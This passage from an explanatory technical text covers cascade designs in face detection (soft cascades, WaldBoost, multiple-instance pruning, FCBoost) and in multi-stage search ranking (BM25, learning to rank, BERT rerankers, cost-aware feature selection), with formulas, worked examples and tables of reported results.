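Calibration is separate from training, so a designer can calibrate the same classifier many times. Engineers usually describe a detector's accuracy with a curve that plots detection rate against false positives. Bourdev and Brandt added speed as a third axis, which turns the curve into a surface. If a detector has time to evaluate an average of 20 features per window, the designer can choose the best combination of detection rate and false positives on the surface at that speed, without retraining the classifier.

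The speed figures come from MIT+CMU, the same standard collection of photographs that Viola and Jones used. *Multiple-Instance Pruning For Learning Efficient Cascade Detectors* (Zhang and Viola, 2007) lists the soft cascade as having 4,943 features, of which it computed an average of 37.1 per window. It was very accurate at that speed. A faster version averaged 25 features but was significantly less accurate. Both were slower than the original Viola–Jones detector, which had a reported average of 8, so the soft cascade improved ease of design more than speed.

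The designer of a soft cascade still has to choose the shape of the curve. Zhang and Viola objected that any choice is arbitrary, because an exponential curve gives no basis for deciding which faces the detector should reject, or when.

Zhang and Viola also found a way to train one long classifier without the small, fixed set of non-faces that Viola and Jones had feared it would require. They started with more than 2 billion non-face windows and trained on a sample of about 4 million examples, which they replaced at intervals. Each new sample left out the non-faces that were already easiest for the classifier. Training a classifier with 700 features took less than two days on one computer.

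### WaldBoost: stop when the evidence is strong enough

*WaldBoost* (Šochman and Matas, 2005) took its thresholds from a statistical theory of when to stop collecting evidence. The statistician Abraham Wald developed this theory in the 1940s for problems such as industrial inspection, where the goal is to accept or reject a batch of goods after testing as few items as possible.

Wald's sequential probability ratio test takes one measurement at a time. After each one, it computes how probable all the measurements so far would be if the window were a non-face, and divides this by how probable they would be if it were a face. Call this likelihood ratio R. The test uses two thresholds, A and B:

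- If R is at least A, stop and answer "non-face".
- If R is at most B, stop and answer "face".
- If R is between A and B, take another measurement.

The thresholds depend on the errors that the user will tolerate. Let m be the share of faces that the test may miss and f the share of non-faces that it may accept. Wald recommended

A = (1 − f) / m

B = f / (1 − m)

Every sequence of measurements that ends in the answer "non-face" is at least A times as probable for a non-face as for a face. The total chance of answering "non-face" is therefore also at least A times as high for non-faces as for faces. That chance is 1 − f for non-faces and m for faces, so 1 − f is at least A × m, and A can be at most (1 − f) / m. The same argument, applied to sequences that end in "face", gives the formula for B.

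If the test may miss 1% of faces and accept 5% of non-faces, then A = 0.95 / 0.01 = 95 and B = 0.05 / 0.99, or about 0.05. If each measurement is independently right 80% of the time, one that indicates a non-face multiplies R by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, and one that indicates a face divides R by 4. The test rejects a window once non-face indications outnumber face indications by four, because 4³ = 64 is below A and 4⁴ = 256 is above it. It accepts a window once face indications are ahead by three.

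This test takes an average of about 5 measurements for a face and 6.5 for a non-face. It misses 0.4% of faces and accepts 1.6% of non-faces. Both error rates are lower than required because R overshoots each threshold. A test that always took the same number of measurements would need 14 to do as well.

For face detection, Matas and Šochman's *Wald's Sequential Analysis for Time-constrained Vision Problems* sets f to zero, which makes A equal to 1/m and B equal to zero. R is always above zero, so the test can never stop early with the answer "face". It can only reject a window or continue, as in the Viola–Jones cascade. The paper sets m to 0.0005, so the detector rejects a window when its score is at least 2,000 times as likely for a non-face as for a face.

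### What Wald proved and what the detector estimates

Wald proved that no other test with the same limits on its errors takes fewer measurements on average. The proof applies to the best possible values of A and B, which are hard to compute. Using the simple formulas instead has a negligible effect on speed. It may push one of the two error rates above its limit, but the sum of the two rates cannot exceed the sum of the limits.

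The theorem also assumes that we know the probability of every possible sequence of measurements, for both faces and non-faces. In Wald's own applications, the measurements were independent and all of the same kind, so their order made no difference and he could find R by multiplying together one simple ratio for each measurement.

The features of a face detector are not independent, and some are more useful than others. Two rectangles that both cover the eyes tend to produce the same result, so multiplying their ratios would count much of the same evidence twice. Estimating the joint probabilities of hundreds of features directly would take far too many examples.

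WaldBoost gets around this with two approximations. It uses the features in the order AdaBoost selects them, and it estimates R from the running sum alone. Suppose that after ten features, 4% of the remaining non-faces but only 0.002% of faces have a sum close to −3. The ratio there is 2,000, so −3 becomes the rejection threshold for the tenth feature. The finished detector has the same form as a soft cascade, with one running sum and a threshold after every feature.

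If AdaBoost could train forever, replacing the measurements with their sum would lose nothing, because the sum would depend only on the true ratio. Matas and Šochman assume that roughly the same relationship holds after a few features. Their detector also has to stop after a limited number of features, and Wald's analysis of tests that are cut short applies only to independent measurements. They therefore describe their detector only as close to optimal.

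The early thresholds are the riskiest because the estimates there are the least reliable. Matas and Šochman therefore estimated the ratios on separate validation examples and smoothed the estimates more than usual, which slows the detector but makes its decisions more conservative. They had 6,350 faces in all. If 0.002% of faces have a certain score, the expected number among 6,350 is about 0.13, so a threshold at that score depends on the tail of a smoothed curve rather than on observed faces. Zhang and Viola criticized WaldBoost on these grounds and warned that it could have low detection rates on new pictures.

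Matas and Šochman tested WaldBoost on the full MIT+CMU set. With 600 features in total, it evaluated 13.92 per window on average, and with 400 it evaluated 10.84. The two versions had similar detection rates, which Matas and Šochman considered comparable to those of the best detectors of the time. A version with 300 features averaged 9.57 but found significantly fewer faces.

The designer of a WaldBoost detector chooses the share of faces it may lose to early rejection, the total number of features, and a final threshold for windows that reach the end. WaldBoost has no stages to size, and the designer does not have to shape a rejection curve.

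### Multiple-instance pruning: one window per face is enough

Zhang and Viola took a trained classifier and asked how early it could reject each window without changing the result. They first chose the final threshold, which determines which faces the complete classifier finds. The classifier will miss some faces because they are too dark or mislabeled, and evaluating hundreds of features on those faces before rejecting them wastes computation.

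This suggests setting the rejection threshold after each feature to the lowest running sum at that point among the training windows that show a face and pass the final threshold. On the training pictures, the resulting detector accepts the same face windows as the complete classifier. It may accept fewer non-faces, because some whose sums would have recovered by the end fall below an earlier threshold. For a given order of features, no other set of thresholds that keeps all these face windows is faster.

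Multiple-instance pruning goes further because a detector needs only one window for each face. Researchers usually count a detection as correct if its position and size are within 50% of the true values, so there may be tens of correct windows around one face. After each feature, the method finds the highest-scoring remaining window for each face and sets the threshold at the lowest of those scores. It then drops any window below the threshold from later calculations.

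The table shows two imaginary faces with two windows each. All four windows end above the final threshold of zero.

| Window | Sum after feature 1 | Sum after feature 2 | Final sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face 1, window a | −1 | 1 | 4 |
| Face 1, window b | −5 | −2 | 2 |
| Face 2, window c | −2 | −1 | 3 |
| Face 2, window d | −4 | 2 | 5 |

To keep all four windows, the thresholds must be no higher than −5 after the first feature and −2 after the second. If one window per face is enough, the first threshold can rise to −2, because the best scores for the two faces are −1 and −2. That removes windows b and d. The best remaining scores after the second feature are 1 and −1, so the second threshold can rise to −1. With both thresholds higher, the detector will reject more non-faces early.

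Window d would have been the better window to keep for the second face. If it had survived the first feature, the second threshold could have been 1 instead of −1. Zhang and Viola acknowledged that their method can miss better thresholds like this one because it sets them in order without looking ahead. Finding the best set would take a much longer search.

They tested a classifier of 700 features on 125 of the MIT+CMU pictures, which contained 483 faces. Each row of the next table uses a different final threshold.

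| Faces found | False positives | Average features, keeping every correct window | Average features, keeping one window per face |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95.2% | 95 | 36.1 | 16.1 |
| 93.2% | 32 | 35.8 | 16.8 |
| 92.5% | 20 | 34.9 | 18.6 |
| 91.7% | 8 | 29.2 | 17.0 |
| 88.8% | 5 | 26.7 | 14.6 |

Requiring only one window per face roughly halved the computation. The detector was sometimes faster when it found more faces. Lowering the final threshold adds difficult faces, which makes early rejection harder, but it also makes more windows around each face acceptable, and the detector needs to keep only one of them.

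Zhang and Viola also compared their thresholds with Bourdev and Brandt's, using the same classifier and a harder set of 3,859 web pictures with 3,652 faces. Their method, multiple-instance pruning, averaged 11.25 features per window, while Bourdev and Brandt's averaged between 8.46 and 56.83, depending on the curve. Multiple-instance pruning had the best detection rate, although the differences were small.

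Both methods kept 97.2% of the faces in the training pictures but found only around 90% in new pictures. The guarantee of losing no face that the complete classifier finds applies only to the training pictures. When pruning, the designer sets only the final detection rate, but must still supply a classifier and decide how many features it has.

### Learning the stages and their sizes together

None of these methods includes speed in the training of the classifier itself. Saberian and Vasconcelos did this with an algorithm called FCBoost, short for fast cascade boosting. It chooses the features, the number of stages and the size of each stage by reducing a single quantity:

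total loss = classification loss + η × average computation on non-faces

The designer sets η, which determines how much accuracy is worth giving up for speed. In each round of training, FCBoost finds the best feature to add to each existing stage and the best feature for starting a new final stage. It then makes whichever change reduces the total loss most.

Suppose η is 0.02 and there are two stages. Adding a feature to the first would reduce the classification loss by 0.010, but every window would have to compute it, which adds 1 × 0.02 = 0.020 to the total. Adding a feature to the second would reduce the classification loss by only 0.008. If 30% of non-faces reach that stage, however, the extra computation adds just 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.006. The second change lowers the total loss by 0.002 and the first raises it by 0.010, so FCBoost adds the feature to the second stage. (This leaves out the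 computation that a new feature saves by rejecting windows sooner.)

A new stage can start from the previous stage's score or, like a Viola–Jones stage, from scratch. If it starts from the previous score, adding it changes no decisions until it gains a feature of its own. Saberian and Vasconcelos trained both versions and tested them on 832 faces, their mirror images and 1,664 non-faces. The version that kept the previous score had the better trade-off between errors and computation at every setting of η.

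This is good evidence for carrying scores forward, because the two versions used the same training method and the same examples. The benefit was mostly speed. With η at zero, the version that carried scores forward made errors on 4.51% of windows and used as much computation per window as computing 11.74 new features. The version with separate stages made slightly fewer errors, 4.15%, but used as much computation as computing 42.54 new features.

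A single classifier without stages had the lowest error rate, 4.03%, and used 50 units. FCBoost could in principle have produced the same classifier, since a cascade may have only one stage. But it never removes a stage it has added, so it can end up with a design that is not the best available.

Saberian and Vasconcelos trained three other methods themselves and compared them with FCBoost on the MIT+CMU faces. One was the multi-exit cascade, an earlier design that also carries scores forward.

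| Method | Faces found at 100 false positives | Average features per window |
|---|---|---|
| FCBoost | 91% | 11.38 |
| Multi-exit cascade | 88% | 80.73 |
| Viola–Jones | 83% | 45.33 |
| WaldBoost | 80% | 28.80 |

FCBoost was the fastest and most accurate, but the older methods did much worse in this comparison than their inventors had reported. Viola and Jones reported finding 92.9% of faces at 95 false positives, using an average of 8 features per window. Matas and Šochman reported averages of 10.84 to 13.92 features for versions of WaldBoost with similar accuracy.

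Differences in training pictures and manual tuning probably explain part of this gap. The retrained Viola–Jones detector used the standard 20 stages with a 50% false positive rate, rather than stages tuned by hand. The comparison suggests that FCBoost does better without manual tuning, but it does not show that FCBoost beats a carefully tuned cascade. The test faces also vary between papers, and Matas and Šochman noted that some groups left out the hardest 5%.

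FCBoost also did well at finding pedestrians in the Caltech Pedestrian data set of labeled street video. At one false positive per ten images, it missed 23% of the pedestrians and took 0.80 seconds per frame. An earlier detector that combined similar image features with a soft cascade missed 30% and took 0.85 seconds. Another detector also missed 23% but took about 16 seconds per frame.

The designer of an FCBoost cascade still chooses η, the number of training rounds, the target detection rate and the kinds of feature. The choice of features matters a great deal. In *A Fast and Accurate Unconstrained Face Detector*, Liao, Jain and Li replaced rectangles with comparisons between pairs of pixels and combined them in decision trees, which let them use a single soft cascade for faces in any pose, including partly hidden faces. Most later detectors learn their features with convolutional neural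 networks, a change that Feng, Yu and colleagues (2021) survey in *Detect Faces Efficiently*.

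## How does a search engine narrow a vast collection to ten results?

A search engine first finds the pages that share words with the query, gives each a rough score, and keeps the best thousand or few thousand. A more accurate model reorders those and keeps perhaps a hundred. The slowest and most accurate model then orders the last few dozen, and the searcher sees the top ten.

By 2016, all the major search engines appeared to rank pages in a cascade, according to Wang, Dimopoulos and Suel in *Fast First-Phase Candidate Generation for Cascading Rankers*. The engines answered billions of queries a day, and their best ranking functions used hundreds of features, so they could not feasibly compute every feature for every page that contained the query's words.

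### The index and the first candidates

Nogueira and colleagues give "Who wrote song killing the blues" as one of the example queries for their three-stage search of 8.8 million passages. The passage that answers it names the songwriter as Roly Salley, a bass guitarist.

A search engine cannot read 8.8 million passages for every query, so it builds an inverted index in advance. Like the index of a book, an inverted index lists the passages that contain each word, usually with the number of times the word appears in each passage. For this query, the engine fetches the lists for "who", "wrote", "song" and so on, and adds up a score for each passage in those lists.

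A search engine may require a passage to contain every word of the query, or just one. Requiring every word leaves far fewer passages to score, and Wang, Dimopoulos and Suel cite earlier experiments in which it did essentially as well as requiring just one. But it can still fail on individual queries. The passage about Salley has "written" where the query has "wrote", so a strict filter would drop it unless the engine also searched for other forms of the word.

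Wang, Dimopoulos and Suel made the first stage about ten times faster by storing in advance, for single words and selected pairs of words, a short list of the highest-scoring documents. Given the query "dog cat mouse", the engine might read the top of the lists for each word and for the pair "cat" and "mouse", then look up the missing scores of a few promising documents. This method can miss a document that a full search would have found, but the final results were nearly as good.

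### BM25: a score from word counts

BM25, the usual formula for the first stage, adds up a contribution from each query word t that occurs in document d:

score(d) = sum over t of w(t) × f × (k + 1) / (f + k × (1 − b + b × L / A))

Here f is the number of times t occurs in d, L is the length of d, and A is the average length of a document. Engineers often set the constants k and b to about 1.2 and 0.75. The weight w(t) is higher for rarer words. In one common version,

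w(t) = ln((N + 1) / (n + 0.5))

where N is the number of documents in the collection and n is the number that contain t. In a collection of 8.8 million passages, a word that occurs in 8 million of them, as "the" might, has a weight of only 0.1. A word that occurs in 10,000 has a weight of 6.8.

The rest of the formula limits the effect of repetition. In a document of average length, one occurrence counts as 1, three count as 1.57, and the total never exceeds 2.2. Longer documents get less credit for the same number of occurrences because they contain more words of every kind. One occurrence in a document of twice the average length counts as 0.71.

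Suppose "killing" occurs in 10,000 passages, "blues" in 20,000, and "song" and "wrote" in 100,000 each. Their weights are then 6.8, 6.1, 4.5 and 4.5. The passage about Salley contains "killing", "blues" and "song" once each and scores about 17 if it is of average length. A passage about other blues songs contains "blues", "song" and "wrote" three times each and scores about 24, although it never mentions "Killing the Blues".

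The counts are invented, but BM25 did make this mistake. It ranked the passage about other songs first and the passage about Salley 621st. The cutoff was 1,000, so the right answer still reached the next stage.

### Reordering the survivors

A web search engine has much more information about a page than the words it contains, such as the words in its title, the text of links that point to it, and how often people click on it (Bruch, Lucchese and Nardini, 2023, *Efficient and Effective Tree-based and Neural Learning to Rank*). One public data set for training rankers has 136 features for each pairing of a query with a page, and another has 700.

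Engineers train a model to rank pages, using examples that people have graded for relevance, because nobody could write a good formula for 700 features by hand. This approach is called learning to rank. LambdaMART, a method that did much to establish it, produces hundreds or thousands of decision trees. Each tree applies a short series of tests to a page, such as whether the title contains every query word, and outputs a number. The page's score is the sum of those numbers.

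This takes far longer than BM25, and delays are expensive. Bruch and colleagues cite an experiment at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, in which answering a tenth of a second faster raised revenue by an estimated 0.6%. Pinterest's engineers therefore run a very lightweight function before their learned ranker. According to *Demystifying Core Ranking in Pinterest Image Search* (2018), this function cuts millions of candidate images to thousands, which the full ranker then orders.

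BERT, the neural language model in Nogueira and colleagues' second stage, moved the passage about Salley from 621st to 1st and the passage about other songs from 1st to 9th. BM25 ignores word order, so it did not score a passage higher for containing the exact phrase "Killing the Blues", but BERT had learned to score matching phrases highly.

Another of their queries, "what causes low liver enzymes", shows what the last stage can add. BERT ranked a passage about *elevated* liver enzymes 1st and one about reduced production of the enzymes 47th. The cutoff was 50, so the passage on reduced production only just reached the last stage. There a second BERT model compared the remaining passages two at a time and moved that passage to 1st and the one on elevated enzymes to 7th.

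### Why a fixed number and not a minimum score?

A face detector checks every window for a face, so a given score means much the same thing in any photograph. A search engine looks for something different with each query, and BM25 scores depend on how many words the query has and how rare they are. A threshold of 15 would keep both passages about blues songs in the example above. But for the query "the song", no passage can score more than 2.2 × (0.1 + 4.5), or about 10, so the same threshold would reject the entire collection.

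Learned rankers often have this problem too. Many learn from pairs of pages and are trained only to score the better page higher. Adding 100 to the score of every page for one query would leave the training error unchanged, so the score by itself is weak evidence of whether a page is good.

A cutoff also fixes the amount of work. If the first stage always keeps 1,000 passages, BERT runs 1,000 times for every query, and engineers can plan for that. A face detector's workload varies from picture to picture because its pass rates do.

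*Intra-Document Cascading* extends the idea to passages within a long document. A small model picks a fixed number of passages, and a large model scores only those, so the large model does no more work on a long document than on a short one. The system was at least four times as fast as a comparable BERT ranker and about as accurate.

A fixed cutoff keeps the same number of pages for every query, even though the number of good pages varies enormously. Suppose 5,000 pages have a good recipe for chocolate cake. A cutoff of 1,000 drops at least 4,000 of them, but a searcher who wants one recipe will hardly notice. The same cutoff would not work for a lawyer who needs all 5,000 relevant documents in a case, since recall could not exceed 20%.

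Other queries have a single good page, such as the login page of a small bank. The later stages then examine 999 useless pages, and nine of them fill the rest of the results list. If there is no good page, the engine still shows ten results, whereas a face detector can report that a photograph contains no faces. Engineers can reduce this problem by choosing a different cutoff for each query, and Nogueira and colleagues mention designs that skip later stages when a query is easy.

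### NDCG: measuring a ranked list

Search researchers often judge a list of ten results by normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), which gives more credit for better pages and for placing them higher. A detection rate is of limited use here because it ignores the order of the results.

People first grade the pages, for example from 0 (poor) to 4 (excellent). In a common version of the measure, a page with grade g has a gain of 2ᵍ − 1, so grades of 0, 2 and 3 have gains of 0, 3 and 7. The gain of the page at rank j is divided by log₂(j + 1), which is 1 at rank 1, about 1.58 at rank 2, and 2 at rank 3. The sum of these is the discounted cumulative gain, or DCG:

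DCG = sum over ranks j of (2ᵍ − 1) / log₂(j + 1)

NDCG is the DCG of the list divided by the DCG of the best possible order, so a perfect list scores 1.

Suppose page A has grade 3, page B has grade 2 and page C has grade 0.

| Order | Calculation | DCG | NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 7 + 3/1.58 + 0 | 8.89 | 1.00 |
| A, C, B | 7 + 0 + 3/2 | 8.50 | 0.96 |
| B, A, C | 3 + 7/1.58 + 0 | 7.42 | 0.83 |
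| B, C, A | 3 + 0 + 7/2 | 6.50 | 0.73 |

Putting the useless page C second instead of third lowers the score only slightly, while moving the best page from first to second lowers it more. NDCG@10 counts only the first ten results.

### Nested rankers: a narrower task for each stage

Matveeva, Burges and colleagues (2006), in *High Accuracy Retrieval with Multiple Nested Ranker*, used stages to make a ranking more accurate rather than to save time. They took an internet search engine's top 2,500 results for each query. One neural network reordered all 2,500, a second reordered the top 1,000, a third the top 100, and a fourth the top 10. A page that missed a cutoff kept its place in the list.

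They trained the networks with RankNet, a method that learns from pairs of pages. If o is the score of the better page minus the score of the worse one, the penalty for that pair is

penalty = ln(1 + e⁻ᵒ)

The penalty is 0.13 when the better page scores 2 points higher than the worse one, and 2.13 when it scores 2 points lower. A mistake near rank 2,000 counts as much as one near rank 1, although only the mistake near rank 1 affects the searcher.

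Matveeva and colleagues give an example from RankNet's training on one query. Between two rounds, the network moved some barely relevant pages from below rank 2,000 to between 500 and 1,000, while the best pages slipped a few places from the very top. The list improved by RankNet's measure because the first change put thousands of pairs of pages in the right order, but the first page of results got worse.

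Removing the low-ranked pages from the training set makes the next network concentrate on the top of the ranking. Viola and Jones similarly trained each stage on the survivors of earlier stages, but they kept every face in the training set, including the difficult ones. Matveeva and colleagues dropped relevant pages that an earlier network had ranked low, because they considered these pages hard to learn from and unlikely to reach the top ten anyway. They found that very few relevant pages fell below the cutoffs.

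On 2,205 test queries, NDCG@10 rose from 0.462 after the first network to 0.467, 0.479 and 0.483 after the next three. This modest gain was nearly the same across five reshuffles of the training data. All four networks in this test were linear and used the same roughly 400 features, so the improvement came from narrowing the task and not from a more powerful model. The exact cutoffs mattered little, since going straight from 2,500 results to 100 still gave a final score of 0.480.

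### The cascade ranking model

Wang, Lin and Metzler (2011), in *A Cascade Ranking Model For Efficient Ranked Retrieval*, named the design and made speed one of its training objectives. Each stage of their cascade adds one weak ranker, which scores pages on a single feature, and the cascade drops some of the remaining pages before it computes the next feature.

They built it with a modified version of AdaRank, which adapts AdaBoost to ranking. AdaRank gives more weight to queries whose results are poorly ordered, rather than to misclassified examples, then looks for the feature that most improves those queries' results. Chen, Gallagher and colleagues (2017), in *Efficient Cost-Aware Cascade Ranking in Multi-Stage Retrieval*, explain that the modified version also accounts for the time each weak ranker needs. The scores accumulate from stage to stage, as in a soft cascade.

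The training objective balances the quality of the results against the time needed to produce them, as FCBoost's total loss later did for face detectors. A slow feature may therefore be worth computing only after pruning has shortened the list of candidates.

Wang, Lin and Metzler tested the model on WT10g, Gov2 and ClueWeb09, standard research collections of web pages. The next table gives the results published with Ivory (*A Hadoop toolkit for web-scale information retrieval research*), the software used for the experiments. Each cell gives the NDCG, followed by the share of the first 20 results that were relevant. Feature pruning is an earlier method of making a ranker faster.

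| Collection | Test queries | Word matching only | AdaRank | Feature pruning | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WT10g | 50 | 0.341, 32.4% | 0.355, 33.5% | 0.349, 33.1% | 0.356, 33.8% |
| Gov2 | 75 | 0.446, 50.9% | 0.474, 53.6% | 0.472, 51.9% | 0.474, 54.5% |
| ClueWeb09 | 25 | 0.275, 34.2% | 0.309, 37.4% | 0.297, 36.2% | 0.306, 37.4% |

Wang, Lin and Metzler describe their cascades as both faster and better than comparable models, but the evidence that they are better than AdaRank is thin. The cascade was ahead by about 0.001 in NDCG on two collections and behind by 0.003 on the third, and with so few queries these differences could easily be chance. It did beat feature pruning on all three. It is safer to conclude that discarding pages along the way lost little or no quality. Viola and Jones likewise found little or no loss when they compared a cascade with a single large classifier.

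Lidan Wang's dissertation, *Learning to Efficiently Rank* (2012), added a version of the method that must return its results within a time limit. The original method could not use models like LambdaMART, a limitation unrelated to its use of cascades, and by 2017 Chen, Gallagher and colleagues considered it less competitive for that reason.

### Neural rerankers

The general design survived because a stage can use any model that shortens a list. *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020) credits Nogueira and colleagues with the first multi-stage ranker to use transformers, the kind of neural network used in BERT and today's chatbots.

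The last stage turns pairwise comparisons into a single order. For each pair of passages, the model estimates the probability that the first is more relevant than the second. With 50 passages, each has 49 of these probabilities, and their sum is its final score. Counting the comparisons each passage wins worked equally well. Using only a passage's highest probability gave worse results than having no last stage, presumably because almost any reasonable passage scores high against the worst of the 50, so this score barely separates the good ones.

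Nogueira and colleagues scored each query by the rank of the first relevant passage. A query scores 1 if that passage is first, 1/2 if it is second, and so on, or 0 if it is not in the top ten. The table shows the average score over 6,837 queries that they had not used in training.

| Stages | Average score |
|---|---|
| BM25 alone | 0.190 |
| BM25, then BERT on 1,000 passages | 0.365 |
| The same, then pairwise comparison of the top 50 | 0.370 |
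| The same, with BERT also pretrained on the passages being searched | 0.379 |

Nearly all of the gain came from the first BERT stage. The pairwise stage helped somewhat more on a second test, built from Wikipedia, which was scored on every relevant passage and not just the first.

This cascade discards the scores from earlier stages, unlike the cascade of Wang, Lin and Metzler. Nogueira and colleagues suggested that later stages might do better if they also used those scores.

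### Staged search in 2025 and 2026

Cascade ranking is still widely used. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Cascade Ranking as One Network*, call it prevalent in large recommendation and advertising systems, which also choose a few items from a huge number. An Amazon paper, *Cost efficiency trade offs for neural cascade rankers in web search*, describes a web search ranker with two stages. The first scores every document using a reduced set of features, and the second applies a larger model with all the features to the highest-scoring documents. Both models are small neural networks, not language models.

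Where engineers do use a large language model, they tend to put it last. ZeroEntropy's *Cascade Rerankers*, a guide from a company that makes reranking models, sketches a pipeline with four steps:

1. A first pass finds 1,000 candidates.
2. A bi-encoder keeps 100. This model converts the query and each document into lists of numbers separately, then measures how similar they are.
3. A cross-encoder keeps 20. Like BERT in Nogueira and colleagues' second stage, it processes the query and a document together.
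4. An LLM judge selects the final 5.

The guide is inconsistent about whether the judge receives 20 candidates or 5, and the pipeline is a vendor's illustration rather than a record of a working search engine. The reasoning is still sound, since sending the language model only a few candidates limits its cost.

A language model can also order a whole list at once. It takes the query and, say, 20 numbered passages, and outputs the numbers in order of relevance. To reorder 100 passages, the engine can start with the bottom 20 and move up the list ten places at a time, so that the best ten of each group are ranked again in the next. This takes nine runs of the model for each query, and reordering 1,000 passages would take 99. A passage that starts near the bottom has to rank in the top half of every group to reach the top, so it must pass a series of small cutoffs even within this single stage.

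## How is a computing budget divided among the stages?

A late stage can use features that require a lot of computation because few pages reach it. The designer of a ranking cascade therefore has to choose the cutoffs and the features together, since the total computation a feature requires depends on how many pages remain at its stage.

### The cost formula

In their 2017 paper on ranking cascades, Chen and colleagues measure cost as the average spent on features per page:

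cost = (N₁C₁ + N₂C₂ + … + N_K C_K) / N

Here Nᵢ is the number of pages that enter stage i, Cᵢ is the computation per page needed for the features that stage i is the first to compute, and N is the number of pages that enter the cascade. The formula is like the one for the average number of features in the Viola–Jones detector, except that it weights each feature by the computation it requires.

Suppose BM25 supplies 5,000 pages and the cutoffs are 1,000 and 100. The feature costs in this example are made up.

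| Stage | Pages entering | Cost of new features per page | Total cost | Averaged over 5,000 pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 100 | 500,000 | 100 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 3,000,000 | 600 |
| 3 | 100 | 36,000 | 3,600,000 | 720 |

The cascade uses an average of 100 + 600 + 720 = 1,420 units of computation per page. Computing every feature for every page would use 39,100 units per page, about 28 times as much. The last stage handles only 2% of the pages but uses about half of the computation.

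The formula leaves out the time that the ranking models themselves take to turn features into scores.

### Defer a feature, or compute it early and reuse it?

A feature that takes 2,000 units of computation per page adds 2,000 units to the average if the first stage computes it, 400 if the second does, and 40 if the third does. This is a strong reason to leave computation-heavy features until few pages remain.

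But once a stage has computed a feature, later stages can reuse it. If the second and third stages both need the 2,000-unit feature, it adds 400 units to the average instead of 440, because the third stage doesn't recompute it. A useful feature also helps an early stage keep the right pages, which may allow a smaller cutoff.

For example, the designer might move a 100-unit feature from the second stage to the first. With the same cutoffs, average computation rises from 1,420 to 1,500 units. But if the better first stage lets the designer lower the first cutoff from 1,000 to 800, the second stage uses 2,900 × 0.16 = 464 units, and the total falls to 200 + 464 + 720 = 1,384. Moving the 2,000-unit feature forward would add 1,600 units, more than the second and third stages use together, so no change of cutoff could offset it.

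### A penalty that drops costly features

With hundreds of features, nobody can try every way of assigning them to stages. Chen and colleagues instead train a simple linear model for each stage, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. The training minimizes

training error + λ × (c₁|w₁| + c₂|w₂| + …)

where wⱼ is the weight of feature j, cⱼ is its cost, and λ sets how much accuracy the designer will give up to save computation.

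Computing a feature takes the engine the same amount of work however small its weight is, so the engine saves computation only when the weight is exactly zero. This kind of penalty, known as L1, can reduce weights to exactly zero. Suppose the training error falls by 3 for each unit of weight on a feature, at least near zero. If λ is 0.002 and the feature takes 1,000 units of computation, the penalty is 2 per unit of weight, so the model uses the feature. If the feature takes 2,000 units, the penalty is 4 and its weight stays at zero. Lowering λ to 0.001 would reduce that penalty to 2, and the model would use this feature too.

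The designer can therefore start with a large λ and lower it at each stage, so that early stages use only a few features that take little compute and later stages use more features. After using the linear model to choose the features, the designer can train a stronger ranker, such as LambdaMART, on them.

Chen and colleagues tried three ways of making features available to the stages. Every stage could also use whatever earlier stages had computed.

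- **Cheapest first.** With three stages, the cheapest third of the features becomes available at the first stage, the next third at the second, and the most expensive third at the last.
- **Best value first.** This also divides the features into thirds, but orders them by importance divided by cost. A feature's importance is how much it reduces the error of a tree-based model trained on all the features.
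- **Free choice.** Every stage can choose from all the features, and only the penalty limits its spending.

### Yahoo: a cheaper cascade that lost accuracy

The first test used a Yahoo data set with 519 features, each requiring between 1 and 200 units of computation. All the new cascades had three stages, with cutoffs of 20 and 10.

| Ranker | NDCG@10 | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| All features, gradient-boosted trees | 0.7872 | 15,988 |
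| All features, LambdaMART | 0.7768 | 15,856 |
| LambdaMART cascade, free choice | 0.7354 | 4,929 |
| LambdaMART cascade, cheapest first | 0.7145 | 1,760 |
| LambdaMART cascade, best value first | 0.7133 | 1,535 |
| Wang, Lin and Metzler's cascade | 0.6506 | 99 |

The best cascade used less than a third as much computation as the best full model, but its NDCG@10 was 0.05 lower. That is a large loss compared with the 0.02 that Matveeva and colleagues gained on their own data by adding three networks.

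The short lists probably explain much of this, since the collection has only about 24 pages per query. At that length, a cutoff of 20 sends 83% of the pages to the second stage, and a cutoff of 10 sends 42% to the third. Dropping pages therefore saves little computation, so the cascade has to do without useful features. The last stage also reorders only ten pages, so it cannot bring a good page that the earlier stages ranked 11th into the top ten.

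Chen and colleagues used the same tree settings in these cascades as in the full models, and noted that tuning them separately for the cascades could improve the results.

### GOV2: most of the gain for 2% of the cost

The second test used GOV2, a collection of government web pages. For each of 150 queries, BM25 supplied 5,000 pages, and the cutoffs were 1,000 and 100. Chen and colleagues built 425 features and estimated their relative costs from timing experiments:

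| Kind of feature | Number | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about the query's single words | 159 | 1 |
| Facts about the query's word pairs | 147 | 100 |
| BM25 score from the initial search | 1 | 1 |
| Facts about the page alone | 9 | 500 |
| Scores for matching single words | 107 | 2,000 |
| Scores for matching word pairs | 2 | 8,000 |

The linear cascades in the next table use the linear models themselves to rank pages.

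| Ranker | NDCG@10 | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 alone | 0.3806 | not counted |
| All features, LambdaMART | 0.4692 | 213,482 |
| Linear cascade, free choice | 0.4440 | 4,717 |
| Linear cascade, cheapest first | 0.4328 | 4,013 |
| Linear cascade, best value first | 0.4315 | 11 |
| Wang, Lin and Metzler's cascade | 0.4177 | 1,249 |
| Linear cascade, free choice, larger budget | 0.4452 | 145,693 |
| LambdaMART cascade, free choice | 0.4333 | 129,529 |

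The free-choice cascade achieved 72% of the full model's improvement over BM25 with 2% of its computation. The cascade that used only 11 units achieved 57%. It could use so few because a 500-unit feature adds only 10 units to the average per page if the cascade computes it for just the last 100 pages. Giving the free-choice cascade about 31 times as much computation raised NDCG@10 by only 0.001.

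A feature that takes little compute may still be useless at a particular stage. Of the 425 features, 306 describe only the query, so in a linear model they add the same amount to every page's score and cannot change the order. Under the rule that uses the least compute-intensive features first, the first stage can choose from about 142 features, and at most one of them, the BM25 score, differs between pages. Tree-based models can combine query features with others, for example to give a matching title more credit when the query is short.

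Chen and colleagues also randomly sampled more than 200 designs for each number of stages from two to five. The next table shows the design with each number of stages that performed best on validation queries, among those that used less than half as much computation as the full model.

| Stages | Cutoffs | NDCG@10 | NDCG@20 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
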